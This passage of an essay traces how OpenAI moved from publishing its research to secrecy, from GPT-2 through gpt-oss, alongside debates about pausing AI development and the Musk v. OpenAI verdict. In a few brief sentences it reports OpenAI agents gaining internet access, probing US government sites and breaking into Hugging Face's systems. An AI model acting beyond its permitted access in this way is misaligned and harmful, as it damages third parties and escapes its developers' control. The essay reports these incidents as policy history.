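Her ranking makes sense if the main worry is that someone will run a dangerous program. It is less useful against a close race, because papers contain the ideas that Bostrom counts in his model, and a capable rival can do the tuning itself. Publishing the objective function would also reveal less about today's language models than she hoped, since much of their behaviour comes from training data and feedback rather than from values listed in the code.

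Developers of open models now do almost the reverse of what Krakovna recommended. They release the trained weights, which let anyone run the system, and keep the data to themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full data recipe needed to meet the standard definition of open source AI. Exceptions outside that group include a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code.

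### Four months behind, and twelve days of rest

Epoch AI estimated that closed developers led open-weight models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the older leader. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on how long a task each model can complete.

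At that pace, if the leader paused for Bostrom's six months, open models would catch up before the pause ended. This seems to support him, but the measurements are uncertain. Private tests suggest that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. If the true gap were eight months, the leader would have time for the six-month fix.

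The lag also differs by skill, which the average doesn't show. In hacking, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. An earlier analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards, a reason that has little to do with pausing. Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used one to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

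More basically, the gap doesn't measure the effect of openness. Nobody knows how large the gap would be if every leading laboratory had published its methods, or if nobody had released any weights. The leader's nearest rivals may also be closed. On one index that Mozilla cites, the top four models on 1 September were all closed. A company that wants six months for safety work has to worry about those rivals first, and keeping its own code secret does not make them wait.

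However, OpenAI's recent pause is evidence that a leading developer can stop even with strong competitors close behind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described this as the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again.

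But OpenAI stopped for 12 days, and Bostrom's example requires about 180. A company can lose 12 days to an ordinary technical problem without falling behind its competitors. OpenAI was also no longer publishing its leading work, so the pause is weak evidence of how long an open laboratory could stop without falling behind. Its competitors did not all stop with it, either. During OpenAI's earlier slowdown that summer, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reports.

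A longer pause would probably require an agreement. The heads of both companies have called for a slowdown, according to Condon, but President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. In September OpenAI said it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman and Brockman still defend competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they write that it "helps prevent a concentration of power", but they also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits would have to bind every developer that could exceed them, which will be harder if there are more such developers.

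## How OpenAI stopped sharing its leading work

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders on 2 January 2016, nearly four months before Wired published its article. A correspondent sent Musk a link to the essay, warned him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world less safe, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The full exchange is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

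Sutskever summarised Alexander's worry about a hard takeoff without arguing against it, and took it as a reason for more secrecy later. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

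Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence of what he thought he was agreeing to, but he plainly didn't object. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Sutskever gave safety as his only reason for becoming less open, and did not mention protecting revenue or staying ahead of rivals.

### The Charter and the price of computing

Those other reasons appeared in 2017. In early 2016, Sutskever thought that ideas mattered more than huge computer clusters. But in June 2017 he told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. Buying them would cost $12 million, slightly more than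 OpenAI spent in all of 2016, and running them would cost another $5–6 million over the next year. He also wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to a new chip, which is hard to reconcile with the founders' hope for many AIs of about the same capability.

Musk also worried about security. That July he forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Anyone can read published research, so he was presumably thinking of work that OpenAI would keep to itself. The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it, and Musk left in February 2018.

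In its Charter that April, OpenAI wrote that it currently published most of its research, but that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. This division between safety-related and other research resembles Bostrom's. The Charter did not itself withhold any research, and OpenAI gave no commercial reason in it for publishing less, although it did expect to need "substantial resources". The Charter also left OpenAI to judge which concerns were serious enough to justify publishing less.

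### GPT-2: a delay of nine months

OpenAI first applied this policy to GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text) that it announced on 14 February 2019. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam.

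Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, objected that there was no evidence GPT-2 could do such harm, and called the decision the opposite of open. The decision was also hard to enforce. In August, two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that each stage gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to look for misuse and study the next model before its release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' news stories out of 10. The three larger versions scored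 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the full model's stories were only slightly more credible than those of the version before it. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. It had found discussion of misuse but no strong evidence of actual misuse.

The safety reason looks sincere here. OpenAI said what it feared, collected evidence, and released the model when the danger seemed modest. The students' replication had also made further delay less useful. OpenAI never released the training data.

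### Investors, and a model for rent

By November 2019, OpenAI had investors. In March it had set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to the Fletcher School at Tufts University, Microsoft could earn up to 100 times its initial investment, or $100 billion, and received no seat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft's total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024.

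Setting up the company gave OpenAI a reason to withhold research, though it did not require OpenAI to do so. When Brockman announced Microsoft's investment, he said OpenAI needed money for computing and would raise some of it by licensing technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Few companies will pay much to license something they can download for free. OpenAI could also no longer assure recruits that it had no shareholders to satisfy. Karen Hao, who interviewed nearly three dozen people for MIT Technology Review, wrote in February 2020 that competition and the pressure to raise money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration.

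GPT-3 followed that spring. OpenAI published a long paper that gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described its design and the mixture of texts used to train it. It withheld the trained model. From June 2020, approved customers could use GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply. OpenAI gave three reasons for this:

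- Selling access would pay for research, including safety research.
- The model was so expensive to run that few outsiders could have used a downloaded copy.
- OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not recall a published model.

Only the last reason is about safety, and it's a good one, since nobody can undo a release of weights. The second reason weakens it somewhat, because if most small businesses could not afford to run GPT-3, most criminals could not either. But computing gets cheaper, and a published model would still have been available once it did.

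None of this explains why OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft could have the underlying model. The arrangement was commercial, though a single large partner is also easier to supervise than the public. Musk wrote on Twitter that it seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

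### GPT-4 and the competitive landscape

OpenAI stopped describing how it had built its best model with the release of GPT-4. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, gives test results and discusses risks at length, but omits the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, how the data was assembled, and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It promised to give further details to some outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

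Sutskever was more candid the next day, when James Vincent of The Verge asked him about the decision. He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, though he expected it to become more important. When asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, giving it away made no sense.

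In January 2016, Sutskever justified secrecy by citing the danger of a hard takeoff. He still expected that danger in 2023, but he withheld GPT-4's details mainly because of competition.

The two reasons overlap. Bostrom argued that a leader needs a margin over its rivals to be able to pause, and secrecy protects that margin whatever the motive. In a document accompanying GPT-4, OpenAI worried that racing would lower safety standards. But the argument works only if the leader uses its margin for safety work, and OpenAI had just put GPT-4 on sale. It had first spent about six months making the model safer, which counts in its favor. Still, a competitor could learn a good deal from the model's number of parameters, while it is hard to see how a criminal who cannot download the model could misuse that number.

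Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic objected most to the secrecy about data. He argued that outsiders who do not know what data a model was trained on cannot easily judge where it will be biased or when it is safe to use. Bostrom had counted this kind of outside scrutiny as an advantage of openness. OpenAI did invite selected experts to test the model before launch, but it set the terms of the testing.

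### The return of open weights

OpenAI continued to share some of its work, such as the code and weights of Whisper, a speech transcription model it released in 2022. But after GPT-2, it released no open-weight language model until August 2025. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the company's highest priority.

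On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two models, called gpt-oss, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. The larger can run on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller on a good laptop. OpenAI also published code for running them. It did not release the training data or the full training code, so the models are open-weight but not fully open source.

| Model | Size | Weights | Training data |
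|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion parameters | Released after nine months | Described, withheld |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Withheld | Described, withheld |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Barely described, withheld |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 117 billion and 21 billion | Released at launch | Outlined, withheld |

OpenAI could not recall the weights once it released them, so it first did what an attacker might do and trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It found that even this version fell short of the high-risk level in its safety rules. This was a better test than anything OpenAI did before releasing GPT-2, but it cannot account for techniques that attackers may invent later.

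OpenAI said the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of its smaller commercial models, on reasoning tests. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its new leading model, without releasing the weights. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort content according to rules the user writes. Its leading models, now the GPT-6 series, remain closed, and people use them through ChatGPT or pay to connect their own software to them. OpenAI has resumed sharing some weights, but its commercial reason for withholding those of its best models is as strong as ever.

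### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors' profits are no longer capped. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI values the foundation's endowment at about $130 billion, according to Claims Journal (2026), but this is an estimate because the company has no public share price.

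California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had won concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring, calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but says it is critical that the nonprofit kept this power. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. These changes affect who profits from OpenAI and who can stop a release, but they do not bring back its early practice of publishing.

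### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024. His first complaint relied on what he called a founding agreement, under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit, keep its technology open except where safety required otherwise, and not keep it secret for commercial reasons. GPT-4 was his main example of a breach. His lawyers wrote that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

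No single signed contract contained all of this. The closest thing to a formal promise of openness was in OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This went further than the launch announcement, but "seek to" and "when applicable" gave OpenAI a great deal of discretion over what to release.

OpenAI answered in March 2024 by publishing Sutskever's email. It argued that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI, and that "open" meant everyone should share the benefits, such as ChatGPT's free version. But in the main text of its post, OpenAI quoted the email only up to the words about not sharing the science and replaced the clause about recruitment with an ellipsis.

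The missing clause shows that Sutskever saw full sharing partly as a temporary way to attract staff, at a time when OpenAI's public statements gave recruits little hint that it would end. The email is good evidence against Musk, who read it and agreed, but it doesn't show that researchers or the public understood "open" in the same way. It also doesn't support secrecy for commercial advantage, which Sutskever never mentioned. Free access to ChatGPT is a benefit, but it doesn't let anyone inspect or modify the model, and OpenAI can withdraw that access.

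### A verdict about dates

Musk dropped the first suit and filed another in federal court on 5 August 2024. The argument gradually moved from published code to charity law. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to immediately block OpenAI's restructuring. According to Fortune (2025), she indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use them for a particular charitable purpose. OpenAI (2025) argued in its request for judgment without a trial that no such trust existed, and that Musk would have no standing to enforce it even if it did.

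The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk told the jurors, "It's not OK to steal a charity." Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and OpenAI said Musk was suing because he had failed to get that control. In closing, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said no evidence showed that Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. He also questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that described starting a for-profit without Musk as "morally bankrupt".

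On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. The law allowed three years for the charitable trust claim, which put the cutoff at August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least that he learned of it, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's complaint on Twitter about GPT-3 also came about 11 months before the cutoff, though the jurors gave no reasons for their finding.

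The verdict rested on a time limit, which bars an old claim whether it is true or false, and the jurors never answered whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose. Both sides overstated the result. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", though they made no such finding. The Decoder (2026) quotes Musk as saying that the only question was "WHEN they did it", but the jury did not find that Altman and Brockman had done anything wrong.

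Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. If he persuades that court that he sued in time, a court would still have to decide the charitable trust claim itself. His antitrust claims could also lead to a second phase of the case. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) thinks the trial testimony about fierce competition in AI won't make those claims easier to prove.

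Even a verdict on the trust claim might not have settled the argument about openness. The jurors would have had to decide what Musk's money was for and whether Altman and Brockman had misused it. A nonprofit can keep its models secret, and a for-profit company can give them away, as Meta did for years with its Llama models. OpenAI could therefore have used its donations properly while breaking its promise to researchers about sharing, or kept that promise while misusing the donations.
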